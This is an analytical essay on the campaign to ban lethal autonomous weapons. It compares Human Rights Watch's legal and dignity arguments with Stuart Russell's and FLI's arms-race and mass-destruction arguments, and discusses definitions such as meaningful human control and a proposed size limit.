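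Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military superiors can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. HRW argued that this doctrine fits machines badly because a machine's error is not a crime, the commander may have had no way to foresee or stop it, and there is nobody to punish afterwards.

Programmers and manufacturers would escape criminal liability for similar reasons. The family's relatives could try to sue, but governments are usually immune from such claims. In the United States, contractors are usually immune too if they built the weapon to the government's specifications and did not mislead it about the dangers. A compensation fund might pay the relatives without a trial, but it would not establish that anyone had done wrong.

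Schmitt argued that a human can still be responsible for a particular attack that no human controlled. Anderson and Waxman objected to giving up a real reduction in deaths just to ensure that there is always somebody to blame. HRW answered that the prospect of punishment deters future crimes and that states already have a legal duty to prosecute war crimes.

The accountability gap covers only killings that nobody intended or could have foreseen, and soldiers who kill civilians by honest mistake often go unpunished too. Governments could close part of the gap by holding commanders responsible for any weapon they launch, although HRW doubts that this would be fair to the commanders. There would be no gap if the weapons never killed unlawfully. But the argument applies even if they make only occasional errors, so it would still hold after a great deal of technical progress.

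### Dignity and public conscience

In *A Hazard to Human Rights*, HRW said that its objection from dignity concerns how the decision to kill is made, and would remain even if the machine never chose a wrong target. HRW argues that every person has inherent worth, and that anyone who decides to kill must be able to understand what is being taken away. It argues that a machine cannot understand this because it is not alive and has nothing to lose. HRW also objected that such a weapon treats a person as a set of data points, which the Campaign now calls digital dehumanisation.

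Arkin's ethical governor would not help here. HRW thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could build one. Its deeper objection was that a machine that follows ethical rules is still not a moral agent, because it cannot be at fault for what it does.

One difficulty with the dignity argument is that an artillery shell does not understand the value of life either, and the crew that fires it may never see the people it kills. HRW can reply that the crew, unlike an autonomous weapon, can consider those people and bear responsibility for killing them. That is true, but it makes dignity depend on an opportunity to reflect that soldiers in battle often do not take. Heyns seems to have recognised this. He objected that delegation rules out deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible", which is a more modest claim than that human killing always respects the victim.

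HRW connected these moral objections to the law through the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. When no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Critics called it a failsafe for rare gaps in the law and saw no such gap here. HRW replied that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons and that only general rules apply to them. Lawyers also disagree about whether humanity and public conscience are independent standards that can make a weapon illegal or only aids to interpreting existing rules. HRW argued that they should be considered either way.

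HRW cited opinion polls as part of its evidence of public conscience. In a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, 56 percent opposed developing and using these weapons, and 67 percent thought they should be banned internationally. In a 2013 survey of Americans, 68 percent of those with a view were opposed, as were 73 percent of active-duty military personnel. The international survey is weak evidence about the conscience of humanity because it averaged fewer than twenty people per country. Opinion could also change as people get used to autonomous machines. In 2018, HRW and the clinic devoted a 46-page report, *Heed the Call*, to the clause.

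### Existing law and the blinding laser precedent

Schmitt and others thought a new treaty unnecessary even if some of these dangers were real. A weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants is already illegal to use, and the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires many states to review new weapons before adopting them. HRW replied that fewer than 30 states were known to carry out such reviews. It knew of no state that had disclosed a decision to reject a weapon, or had stopped developing one because it failed a review. The reviews also concern warfare, so they would miss weapons governments intended for their police.

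At the Campaign's launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) argued that the ban had to come early because investment, technological momentum and new military doctrine would soon make the weapons impossible to stop. It later added the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious or irreversible damage. Anderson and Waxman were just as uncertain about the technology, but they did not want governments to ban weapons in advance that might turn out to spare civilians.

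Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 memorandum for CCW delegates, draws on the records of the 1995 negotiations to discuss the precedent of blinding lasers. Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross brought together experts, some of whom appealed to the Martens Clause. The Red Cross later publicised photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. It warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would soon reach terrorists and criminals. Participants pointed out that the richest armies would keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most, and Human Rights Watch thinks this helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

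Governments disagreed in 1995 about whether blinding lasers were already illegal. India thought they were, and Argentina thought the law had a gap, but both supported a protocol. The United States had invested in the technology and agreed to give it up as long as it could keep lasers for targeting and measuring distance. The protocol therefore covers only lasers intended to blind as at least one of their combat functions. Armies continued to guide bombs with lasers, and surgeons later used them to correct eyesight. HRW cited these uses to reassure people who worried that a ban on autonomous weapons would hold back self-driving cars.

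HRW acknowledged that blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon that would not have changed warfare very much, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that might transform it. HRW argued that this difference made a ban more urgent. The difference also makes a ban much harder to get, because the United States could easily do without the blinding lasers it gave up. HRW suggested that stigma may have helped keep blinding lasers out of every war since, though their limited usefulness may have helped too.

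By this time Human Rights Watch was quoting the AI researchers' 2015 letter on cheap weapons and black markets, and citing it for the claim that the technology was "years, not decades, away".

### The case in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) still wrote that humans made the final decisions on specific attacks. By August 2026, the ICRC was telling governments in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that autonomous weapons "are already a reality". It added that their users were unlikely to know who or what the weapons would strike, or when and where. A month later, Human Rights Watch referred to growing reports of their use on the battlefield. Landmines and cluster munitions, which governments banned after seeing their effects, are therefore now closer precedents than blinding lasers, which armies never fielded.

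HRW has also put more weight on human rights law, which it first applied to the subject at length in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014). This law applies in peacetime, so it covers the police. Officers may use lethal force only to protect life, in proportion to the threat and as a last resort. In *A Hazard to Human Rights*, HRW saw little prospect of a machine that could calm a standoff as an officer can, a bold prediction when millions of people were already talking to chatbots. It also warned that governments could use such weapons to frighten people away from protests, a concern that applies whether or not machines can calm a standoff.

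The arguments about distinction now have some evidence from real wars. HRW has criticised Israel's use in Gaza of Gospel and Lavender, two software systems that suggest targets. Some such tools may locate people through their mobile phones, although phone masts give only a rough position and cannot show who is carrying the phone. Others search a population for people who resemble known targets. HRW accepts that these tools are not autonomous weapons, because a person still decides whether to attack. But their use suggests that a person's approval may not be much of a safeguard, and that bad data may lead machines to misidentify civilians, which is a more concrete problem than the lack of human empathy that HRW had stressed earlier.

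Bias was a minor theme in HRW's early reports and is now a major one. HRW cites a study of three commercial systems that classified people's sex from photographs. Their error rates were at most 0.8 percent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they exceeded 20 percent in one system and 34 percent in another. Better training data can reduce such errors, but not always. One researcher tested a model that would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, and more data only increased the model's confidence that wheelchairs move forwards.

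Advances in AI have strengthened the accountability argument more than any other argument for a ban. In 2012 HRW could only suppose that commanders would find complex software unpredictable. The problem is now familiar because deep learning systems learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and even their designers often cannot explain a particular output. It is harder to blame an operator for failing to foresee what the designer cannot explain. But the same advances have made HRW's claims about what machines will never recognise harder to defend.

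HRW now wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, and no longer asks for a single absolute ban. *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement Docherty delivered for Human Rights Watch in Geneva on 1 September, urged governments to keep a detailed paragraph on human control in their draft text. Under that paragraph, armies would limit the duration, area and number of attacks, only a person could change a weapon's targets, and someone would be able to switch the weapon off. These limits address the old problem that a commander's judgment goes out of date after launch.

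The experts finished their text four days later. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and some other governments insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version does not mention ethical considerations or human rights law, only international humanitarian law. It therefore no longer contains the moral objections that would apply even to a perfect machine. It treats human control as a way of obeying the laws of war, so a government could one day argue that its machines obey those laws well enough with very little human control.

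## The AI researchers' case, and where it contradicts the humanitarian one

The AI researchers' case for a ban hardly mentions the laws of war, so a government could not answer it by showing that its machines obeyed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), listed with 34,378 signatures, is four paragraphs long. Its only remark on whether the weapons would be lawful is that they will soon be feasible "practically if not legally". The word "civilians" occurs once, in a sentence about how other uses of AI could make battlefields safer for them.

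### The letter's argument

The signatories first predicted that armies would be able to deploy autonomous weapons within years, such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who fit a description. If the weapons had been decades away, governments could reasonably have waited.

The signatories then mentioned the usual arguments on each side, that replacing a country's soldiers with machines could reduce its casualties but might also make its leaders readier to go to war. They did not try to settle that dispute. For them the main question was whether to start a global arms race in AI weapons, which they thought "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with developing them.

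The letter does not explain why one country's move would force the others to follow, but the reasoning is familiar. A country that keeps humans in control may lose to an enemy whose weapons react faster, so each country buys autonomous weapons for its own safety and all of them end up less safe. In Scientific American, Asaro similarly described an arms race as states pursuing short-term advantage at the expense of everyone's long-term interests, including their own. There was some evidence that officials thought this way. *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer 2016) quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, as saying that his country would not let machines decide to kill, but that it might face a competitor more willing to do so and would then have to decide how to compete.

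The arms race also explains why the signatories asked for a treaty and did not promise to stay away from weapons work themselves. Russell told Communications of the ACM that a person could in theory build AI weapons to defend a country against an unprovoked AI attack by a larger enemy and still consistently argue for a ban. One researcher's refusal would not stop a race, but an agreement among governments might. This position is very different from the code of conduct Russell remembers suggesting to HRW. It is also hard to reconcile with HRW's moral objection, because if it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill someone, it is still wrong in self-defence.

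Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare or expensive materials, so the signatories expected every significant military power to mass-produce them. The weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and would sooner or later reach the black market. Terrorists, dictators and warlords could then use them to assassinate opponents, control a population or kill the members of one ethnic group.

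Mark Gubrud, the arms control scholar who had watched Russell speak in Geneva, signed the letter but dismissed the threat from small groups as a James Bond fantasy. He said autonomy would not enable North Korea to defeat the United States, and that the real danger was a new cold war between the major powers. If Gubrud is right, the danger of an arms race between major powers is still reason enough for a ban, but the letter's most frightening examples are much less relevant.

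The signatories' last reason was to protect the reputation of their own field, a professional interest that HRW did not have. They wrote that most AI researchers did not want to build weapons and did not want others to provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits.

The researchers therefore concluded that governments should ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They cited earlier treaties that had worked, but did not discuss whether the major powers would join a ban or comply with it. Their argument does not depend on machines making mistakes, since a weapon that always hit its intended target would spread just as far as an unreliable one and would probably sell for more on the black market.

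### Weapons of mass destruction

A Kalashnikov is cheap and easy to obtain, but each one needs a person to fire it, so using a thousand at once takes a thousand people willing to shoot. Russell realised that autonomous weapons remove this limit. By definition, nobody has to supervise them after launch, so one person can launch as many as he or she can afford.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell compared this to how Google answers billions of queries by adding computers instead of hiring billions of people. Computer scientists call such a system scalable. "When you have scalable death," he said, "you have a weapon of mass destruction."

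Russell made the argument again in June 2023 to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said that a large enough swarm of small armed drones could kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb, but that such drones would spread the way small arms do. About 100 million AK-47s are already outside government hands. He imagined that each drone might eventually cost as little as a landmine, about £6.

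In his 2022 essay, Russell argued that autonomous weapons might be more dangerous than nuclear ones. An attacker could choose the victims, for example every male between 12 and 60 in a city, and would leave the buildings standing. An attack could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line at which other countries would feel obliged to react. As a precedent, he cited a 1966 letter in which American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons would become cheap weapons of mass extermination. President Nixon renounced biological weapons three years later.

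Russell told the Lords that this was the AI community's "principal argument" and that many of its leaders had signed open letters stating it. That slightly overstates what was in the 2015 letter. Its signatories wrote about mass production and ethnic killing, but they never used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" or said that one person could launch a million weapons. The phrase is in the title of an essay Asaro published a week later, but he meant wars between autonomous weapons that nobody could predict or contain.

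Russell wanted a ban to apply to the manufacture of the physical weapons. He accepted that trying to contain the software was probably futile, which invites the objection that terrorists could copy it despite a treaty. The terrorist group Isis had fitted explosives to civilian drones, but he thought autonomy gave no advantage on so small a scale, because human pilots were still more effective. Isis could not have secretly built a factory to make millions of drones, so it would have had to buy them, which would have been possible only if some country had first allowed its manufacturers to produce them.

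This answer makes a treaty between governments relevant to terrorism, which Gubrud thought a distraction. It also means the danger depends on somebody deciding to mass-produce the weapons, and in 2023 Russell told Zeta Alpha that nobody had yet made a large-scale effort to do so. His prices and death tolls were projections. He also acknowledged that the argument applies mainly to small weapons aimed at people, because nobody is going to buy a million autonomous submarines.

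### Russell's objections to the humanitarian case

HRW argued that machines were dangerous because they could not tell people apart. Russell saw danger in the ability itself, because software that reliably picks out soldiers in a crowd needs only a different instruction to pick out young men or members of a minority. Improvements in that ability therefore weaken HRW's argument and strengthen his.

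He rejected the claim that machines would keep hitting the wrong people. In the Zeta Alpha interview, he said the claim was "sort of an insult" to an AI researcher, and that his reaction had been "I bet you we can solve that problem". Toby Walsh, who presented the 2015 letter with him, told Communications of the ACM that AI could identify targets better than people, with people still making the final decision to fire. Walsh thought this would help prevent disasters like the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The letter's two best-known spokesmen therefore expected software to become good at a task that HRW was telling governments it would probably never master.

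By 2022 Russell had come to think the focus on accidental targeting was "a strategic mistake". If critics object that a weapon is inaccurate, a government can promise to make it more accurate. American and British delegates in Geneva have argued that automated targeting would reduce the risk to civilians, and that becomes more plausible as the technology improves. Russell thought both sides were wrong to concentrate on accuracy. The delegates assumed that armies would use autonomous weapons much as they had used drones. If more people used them, more often and for different purposes, many more civilians could die.

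He was also less enthusiastic about HRW's other arguments. On the accountability gap, he reported the reply from supporters of the weapons that the law already covers anyone who launches an attack with criminal intent or through criminal negligence. He took moral objections seriously, but did not think they would sway the governments that mattered most, "especially when they distrust the morality and honor of all the other governments". So in Geneva in 2015 he appealed to national self-interest. Eight years later he told the Lords that cheap weapons of mass destruction were "not an ethical issue" but a matter of common sense, and that people need no elevated ethical theory to understand why supermarkets don't sell nuclear weapons.

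HRW could not describe its own case that way, because it thought a machine's decision to kill was wrong even when the machine chose the right person. The two groups could support the same treaty without settling this disagreement, but they would have to decide which reason to give first to each audience.

The appeal to self-interest has not clearly worked any better. Russell suspected that the American and British delegates who disliked his Geneva talk wanted to stay ahead of enemies who would develop AI weapons anyway. In 2023 he called their mistake the "sole ownership fallacy", the assumption that only one's own side will have the new weapon. His diagnosis seems right, but years of argument had evidently not corrected the mistake. He also told the Lords that until the previous year, the US Congressional Research Service's briefing on autonomous weapons had listed the arguments for and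 against them without mentioning mass destruction.

Russell's own essay gives two examples of moral objections from people he might have expected to ignore them. Roger Carr, the chairman of the arms company BAE Systems, said in 2016 that it was "fundamentally wrong" to let machines decide to kill. A year later General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, told Congress that it was not reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. Neither the American nor the British government went on to support a ban. Since both arguments have so far failed to persuade powerful states, it is hard to say which is more persuasive to them.

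### Accuracy and the number of attacks

More accurate weapons can still hit the wrong target more often in total if an army uses them more. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks in a year with weapons that hit the wrong target 20 percent of the time. It makes 200 mistakes. Engineers then reduce the error rate to 1 percent. Because the weapons are now cheap and commanders trust them, the number of attacks rises to 100,000, and the army makes 1,000 mistakes. To make fewer mistakes than before, it would have to carry out fewer than 20,000 attacks a year with the better weapons.

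In this example, the American and British claim about precision would be true of each attack but false of the war as a whole. HRW's forecast about technology would have been wrong, because machines would have become quite good at telling targets apart. But its fear for civilians would have come true. HRW could therefore have argued from the growing number of attacks, without predicting what machines would never learn. The existing legal rules would not help much, since proportionality applies to one attack at a time and doesn't limit how many attacks an army may carry out. The dignity objection would apply just as strongly to the 99,000 attacks that hit the intended target.

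The example supports Russell's point that accuracy matters less than how much people use the weapons. It does not cover his argument about mass destruction, which concerns attackers who mean to kill civilians. A swarm that is sent to kill every man in a city and does so has an error rate of zero.

The example depends on the assumption that attacks would rise a hundredfold. If the army replaced 1,000 inaccurate attacks with 1,000 accurate ones, it would make 10 mistakes instead of 200, and banning the more accurate weapons would lead to more deaths. The disagreement with people who defend the weapons on humanitarian grounds is therefore partly about how armies will behave when attacking becomes cheap. HRW's evidence that armies used cluster munitions far more widely than the munitions' defenders had suggested is more relevant to that question than its doubts about sensors.

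Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons who appeared on the FLI podcast with Russell, agreed that 10,000 drones with a very low error rate could still make many errors. He added that drones in a swarm share information, so one drone that mistakes a bus for a tank might pass the mistake on to all the others. An army could therefore measure an error rate of 1 percent when testing its drones one at a time and still see thousands of them make the same mistake at once.

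### "20 to 30 years" or "18 months, tops"

Russell complained that HRW "insisted" on a forecast of 20 to 30 years, when his colleagues in robotics expected 18 months at most. This is unfair to HRW, which was repeating other people's forecast. *Losing Humanity*, the Campaign's page on HRW's 2012 report, attributes it to "some military and robotics experts".

The two groups were probably also imagining different machines. Russell thought a self-driving car must hardly ever make a mistake, but an army would be content with a weapon that works 80 percent of the time, and could send three if it was worried about failure. HRW was thinking about machines that would replace soldiers and have to judge who was a civilian. A robot that can do that lawfully is much harder to build than one that only has to find a person and explode.

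By Russell's standard, such weapons were already on sale. In the FLI podcast, he cited Israel's Harpy, a small aircraft that can circle over an area for hours and dive on anything that matches a radar signature. In 2017 the Turkish company STM advertised the Kargu, a much smaller drone, as capable of autonomous attacks on people. A UN report later described Kargus hunting down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. In 2023 Turkey's ambassador in Geneva denied that the Kargu had ever been autonomous or advertised as such, but Russell had kept a copy of the advertisement.

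The researchers were therefore much closer to the truth about when the weapons would be feasible, but less accurate about what would follow. Russell told the Lords that most people in AI were surprised at how slowly armies had introduced the weapons, since the technical problem was easier than building a self-driving car.

The longer forecast suited HRW's demand for an early ban, but it also gave opponents a reason to wait. When Russell addressed CCW delegates in November 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction when such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Supporters of a ban had given almost the same figure a few years earlier, though HRW had switched to the researchers' forecast by the end of 2015.

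### Comparison with earlier campaigns

Russell was not the only critic who wanted the Campaign to succeed. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), Rosert and Sauer, both political scientists in Germany, asked whether a strategy that had worked against other weapons would work against this one. Frank Sauer was also a member of ICRAC, and had used the distinction argument himself in a 2016 article, writing that software was unlikely to be able to make such judgments in the foreseeable future.

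Rosert and Sauer compared the Campaign with the efforts that led to the bans on blinding lasers in 1995 and landmines in 1997. The two cases make a useful pair because governments banned blinding lasers inside the CCW before armies had fielded them, but banned landmines outside it after decades of use. The researchers used earlier work on how international norms arise to list what successful campaigners do, then checked each campaign against the list. Successful campaigners describe the problem in a simple and emotional way that fits existing rules, win over influential organisations and governments, and choose a forum in which a ban can pass.

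By May 2020 the Campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and many governments acknowledged its influence on the talks. It was less successful at describing the problem. Opponents of the earlier weapons had messages that anyone could understand: "Blinding is cruel; mines maim civilians." Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury. They are also not a distinct type of weapon, since designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and the result may look exactly like a remotely operated one. This makes it hard to draw the clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons that stigma depends on.

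Rosert and Sauer also thought the Campaign had chosen the wrong argument. It claimed that machines could not distinguish civilians from combatants, an argument modelled on the case against landmines and cluster munitions. But a landmine will never be able to tell a soldier from a child, while software might learn to. They warned that technical progress could make the argument "obsolete", and that autonomous weapons might one day comply with the law at least as well as remotely operated ones.

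This is almost exactly Russell's objection, but Rosert and Sauer drew the opposite lesson. Russell wanted to talk less about ethics and more about national interest, while they wanted the Campaign to put human dignity first, because no improvement in accuracy can answer the dignity objection and because the public was likely to react to it more strongly. The polls give them some support. In the 2015 international survey that HRW cited, the most common main reason for opposing the weapons was that humans should always make decisions about life and death.

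They also recommended that campaigners ask for a positive legal duty to keep weapons under human control, an idea the Campaign had begun to adopt in 2019, rather than a ban on a type of weapon that nobody could define neatly. They advised campaigners to stay in the CCW and press its members to decide by majority vote, since the convention itself does not require consensus. Separate talks looked premature because only 30 states then supported a ban, and none was leading the effort as Canada had led the one on landmines.

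Both of the study's comparison cases succeeded, so it cannot show whether campaigns with the same features sometimes fail, and Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that they cannot say which features matter most. Dignity was not the main argument in either case, so the recommendation to lead with it is a reasoned judgment about a new kind of weapon, without precedent in the campaigns they studied. Russell would presumably add that arguing from dignity does not address military leaders' worries about China.

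### Whether two arguments could split the coalition

Rosert and Sauer saw no rift between the AI researchers and the NGOs, and described FLI as fully in line with the Campaign's goals and echoing its message. A year earlier, Şerif Onur Bahçecik had seen more of a difference in *Civil Society Responds to the AWS* (2019), which traced how activists described the weapons as their network grew from a group of experts to include large NGOs. At first they presented "killer robots" as a threat to international security and to civilians in war. Later they added the idea of a weapon of mass destruction that could be used against people in Western countries. Bahçecik warned that such discordant approaches could endanger efforts to form a broad coalition.

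The two descriptions imply different victims. HRW had in mind a family in a war zone whom a foreign army kills by mistake, while the mass-destruction argument is meant to make people in rich countries imagine an attack on their own cities. Most of the governments that supported a ban in 2020 were in the global South, and they might have felt that a campaign about Western cities had little to do with them. They might also have wondered why the danger had become urgent only when it threatened other countries.

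There is little sign that the discord between the two arguments hurt the Campaign. Ambassadors from the global South had responded most favourably to Russell's 2015 talk. The Campaign had 54 member organisations when the researchers released their letter and almost three times as many five years later. The number of states calling for a ban rose from 14 in October 2016, by Sauer's count, to 30 in 2020. None of this proves that the researchers' argument helped, and the coalition might have grown faster with a single message, but it kept growing. The more serious risk was that the two arguments would lead to different treaties, because fear of cheap swarms is a reason to ban small weapons aimed at people, while the dignity objection applies to a machine of any size.

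### The coalition's best reply

The coalition's best answer to Russell is that its case never depended on accuracy alone. In *Making the Case*, its 2016 reply to critics, Human Rights Watch rejected the "false presumption" that better technology could deal with all the dangers. It wrote that "no technological improvements can solve the fundamental problem" of letting a machine decide who dies. Most of the report's arguments would still hold if engineers solved the problem of the child with the toy gun.

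Russell's criticism therefore fits HRW's emphasis better than its whole argument. Rosert and Sauer also found that the Campaign's early message relied heavily on distinction. People who heard only that message could easily have concluded that more accurate machines would be acceptable.

HRW could also reply that Russell was counting on a solution to only the easiest part of the problem. Proportionality requires judgment, not just the perception needed to recognise a rifle. Russell agreed when the Lords asked him about testing. He said companies already test AI systems for something like distinction, but proportionality and military necessity depend so much on the wider situation that it would be very difficult to build a machine that judged them reliably, or even to design a laboratory test for one.

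His evidence also showed that distinction might remain difficult in war. Researchers have caused an image-recognition program to classify a toy turtle as a rifle by making almost invisible changes to its surface. An enemy who obtained a weapon's software could use the same technique to disguise a tank, or to make the weapon mistake a lamp post for a tank and attack a street. Better average accuracy would not remove this danger, because the enemy would look for the cases in which the software fails. HRW had argued that programmers could not foresee every situation, and his evidence gave a technical reason why they might not.

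Russell's phrase "strategic mistake" is hardest to reconcile with his own account of what the warning about distinction achieved. In the 2022 essay, he acknowledged that distinction was one of the main concerns that first brought autonomous weapons to the CCW. He told the Lords that the warning had also helped to slow the weapons' introduction. American policymakers had told him that they were worried about breaking international humanitarian law, and he traced that worry to Christof Heyns's 2013 report for the UN.

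He explained the legal reason with the example of an air strike on a wedding. A commander who mistakes the guests for fighters may have acted in good faith. But a commander who launches a weapon after experts have warned that it cannot tell guests from fighters has deliberately chosen an indiscriminate weapon, and is in much more serious legal trouble. Even without a treaty, the warning therefore gave armies a reason to hesitate. Russell may still be right about the long run, because the hesitation will fade if the weapons become reliable. It would be fairer to say that the distinction argument was a good first argument that campaigners relied on for too long.

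### Where the two cases support each other

The two arguments are mostly about different people. HRW's legal case is about whether armies that want to obey the law, or appear to, could do so with these weapons, while the mass-destruction argument is about people who intend to break it. A warlord who sends drones to kill an ethnic group violates the rule of distinction even if the drones identify their targets perfectly. The law already forbids such an attack but cannot prevent it, so someone who cares about civilians has a reason to stop factories from producing the weapons. Likewise, someone who worries about proliferation has a reason to care about HRW's arguments, which discourage responsible armies from creating a market for the weapons.

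The two cases fit together particularly well on dictators. The AI researchers expected autonomous weapons to reach rulers who wanted more control over their people, but did not explain why such rulers would prefer these weapons to ordinary troops. HRW gave a reason, which is that soldiers may disobey. Russell's point about numbers strengthens HRW's concern, since a ruler would need neither loyal soldiers nor many operators.

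Both groups also worried about wars that start or spread by accident. Sauer compared the risk with stock markets, where trading programs have reacted to one another in unforeseen ways and lost large sums. Two hostile swarms of autonomous weapons could not train together, so nobody could test how they would interact. This danger would remain even if both swarms were very accurate, and the argument does not depend on terrorists or on any theory of dignity.

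FLI did not keep to Russell's version of the case. Emilia Javorsky, who led its work on autonomous weapons, put the moral objection first. She introduced the 2021 podcast by asking whether the world wanted "to cede the decision to kill humans to algorithms", then turned to escalation and proliferation. Two years later, Russell told the Lords that the core of the argument was not ethical.

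## Which weapons should be banned

The two groups' first demands were much alike, even though fear of cheap swarms and moral objections to killing by machine could have led to different treaties. The Campaign wanted governments to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The AI researchers wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The researchers did not specify whether the ban should cover production or only use, though a ban on use alone would hardly have prevented the arms race they feared.

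### "Meaningful human control"

*Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) credits the NGO Article 36 with introducing the phrase "meaningful human control", which it began using in 2013. The phrase describes what a person has to do, whatever the machine is capable of, so nobody has to decide how much autonomy makes a machine "fully autonomous". The word "meaningful" also excludes token control, such as an operator pressing a button whenever a red light comes on. Human Rights Watch (2016) combined the two terms, describing fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and attack targets without meaningful human control "over individual attacks".

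The AI researchers adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" while still unsure what it meant. Two months before the letter, Russell had complained in *Nature* that nobody had defined "meaningful". Using the phrase anyway made some sense, because a vague standard lets people support the same demand before they agree on the details. The Campaign's founders had put off their own definitions for much the same reason.

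But the vagueness of "meaningful human control" gave the letter's demand two possible meanings. The letter had already defined autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets "without human intervention". If meaningful control requires a human to intervene in each attack, every autonomous weapon is beyond such control and the phrase adds nothing. If, however, a commander can control a weapon in advance, by restricting where it searches, for how long and for what, the demand was for a ban only on weapons without such restrictions. The Campaign later based its policy on this second idea.

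### "Offensive"

The AI researchers did not explain what they meant by "offensive" either. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones from their definition of autonomous weapons, but only because humans choose the targets. They probably used the word "offensive" to exempt missile defences, which navies already relied on and hardly anyone wanted to ban. In his 2022 essay, Russell exempted these defences for a different reason, calling them autonomous but not lethal because they shoot at missiles rather than people.

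The word "offensive" would cause trouble in a treaty because most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. An army that releases a swarm of drones to kill invading soldiers is defending its country, yet such swarms are the kind of weapon that alarmed the letter's signatories. Negotiators could not have taken a distinction from the law of armed conflict, since the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". They would have had to invent one, and every government would have wanted its own weapons classed as defensive. The Campaign never adopted the word, and FLI does not use it in its current demands.

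### Four weapons under the two definitions

The table applies both demands to four weapons, each of which, once activated, finds and attacks targets without anyone approving the attack. Israel's radar-seeking Harpy and the American Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from missiles, have existed for years. The submarine is a particularly difficult case because radio signals hardly penetrate seawater, so people on shore could not easily supervise it.

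| Weapon | The Campaign's demand in 2013 | The AI researchers' letter in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| A swarm of small drones that hunts people | Ban | Ban. Armed quadcopters were the letter's own example. |
| A munition that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it | Unclear. It selects its own target, but the Campaign was mainly concerned with future weapons. | Probably ban, unless limits on time and area count as meaningful human control. |
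| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Allow in practice. Campaigners found such guns acceptable, though they had no agreed definition that excluded them. | Allow, because the gun is defensive. |
| An armed unmanned submarine that chooses which ships to attack | Ban | Ban if it hunts enemy ships. Unclear if it guards home waters. |

The swarm is the only case for which the researchers and HRW both have a simple answer. They were most likely to disagree about a submarine guarding its own country's coast. The researchers could have called it defensive, but HRW's objections would apply to it as much as to an attacking submarine.

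According to Sauer, some CCW members tried early on to classify systems like Phalanx as "automatic" to keep them out of a debate about autonomy. He thought the search for a definition was a mistake from the start. Nuclear arms control worked by defining and counting hardware, but inspectors cannot count autonomous weapons that look just like remotely operated ones.

He preferred to ask which tasks the machine performs. An attack involves finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it and engaging it. Many drones already fly between waypoints by themselves, which automates part of the first task and worries few people. An autonomous weapon performs all five tasks. By this test, Harpy and Phalanx are both autonomous weapons, and governments have to decide what to do about them rather than exclude them by definition.

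### The size limit considered in Boston

In late 2019 Max Tegmark, the FLI co-founder, invited a small group to his house in Boston to see whether a friendly discussion could achieve what public argument had not. The group included both advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons, among them AI researchers and people with military, diplomatic and arms control backgrounds. Russell, who took part, recalls that they seemed to make no progress until they began to consider compromises. One was to require every autonomous weapon to have a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would rule out small anti-personnel weapons.

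The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Russia had invented a musket ball that exploded inside its victim, and its diplomats feared an arms race over it. They called a meeting at which governments agreed to ban exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams, which still allowed armies to use artillery shells. Russell thinks the ban still holds, at least approximately.

A similar limit would directly address Russell's main fear. He had imagined a shipping container holding a million quadcopters, each smaller than a tin of shoe polish and carrying three grams of explosive. The limit would prevent that kind of attack while letting the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so none of them would need to fear falling behind. It would also be easier to verify than a limit on autonomy, because inspectors can weigh a drone but cannot see how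 autonomous it is.

A size limit would ban only one of the four weapons in the table, the swarm. It would allow a large armed vehicle that drives through a town choosing which people to shoot, a weapon that both groups had wanted to ban.

Russell wrote in 2022 that an agreement of this kind would be better than nothing, especially after the CCW talks failed again in 2021, but "far from ideal". Governments would in effect have accepted that machines can decide whom to kill. He also expected constant pressure on the limit as manufacturers competed to make cheaper and more agile weapons, and he thought a black market was likely. If the minimum weight were five kilograms, a company could lawfully sell a six-kilogram drone that hunts people. A container would hold far fewer than a million of these, but it could still hold thousands.

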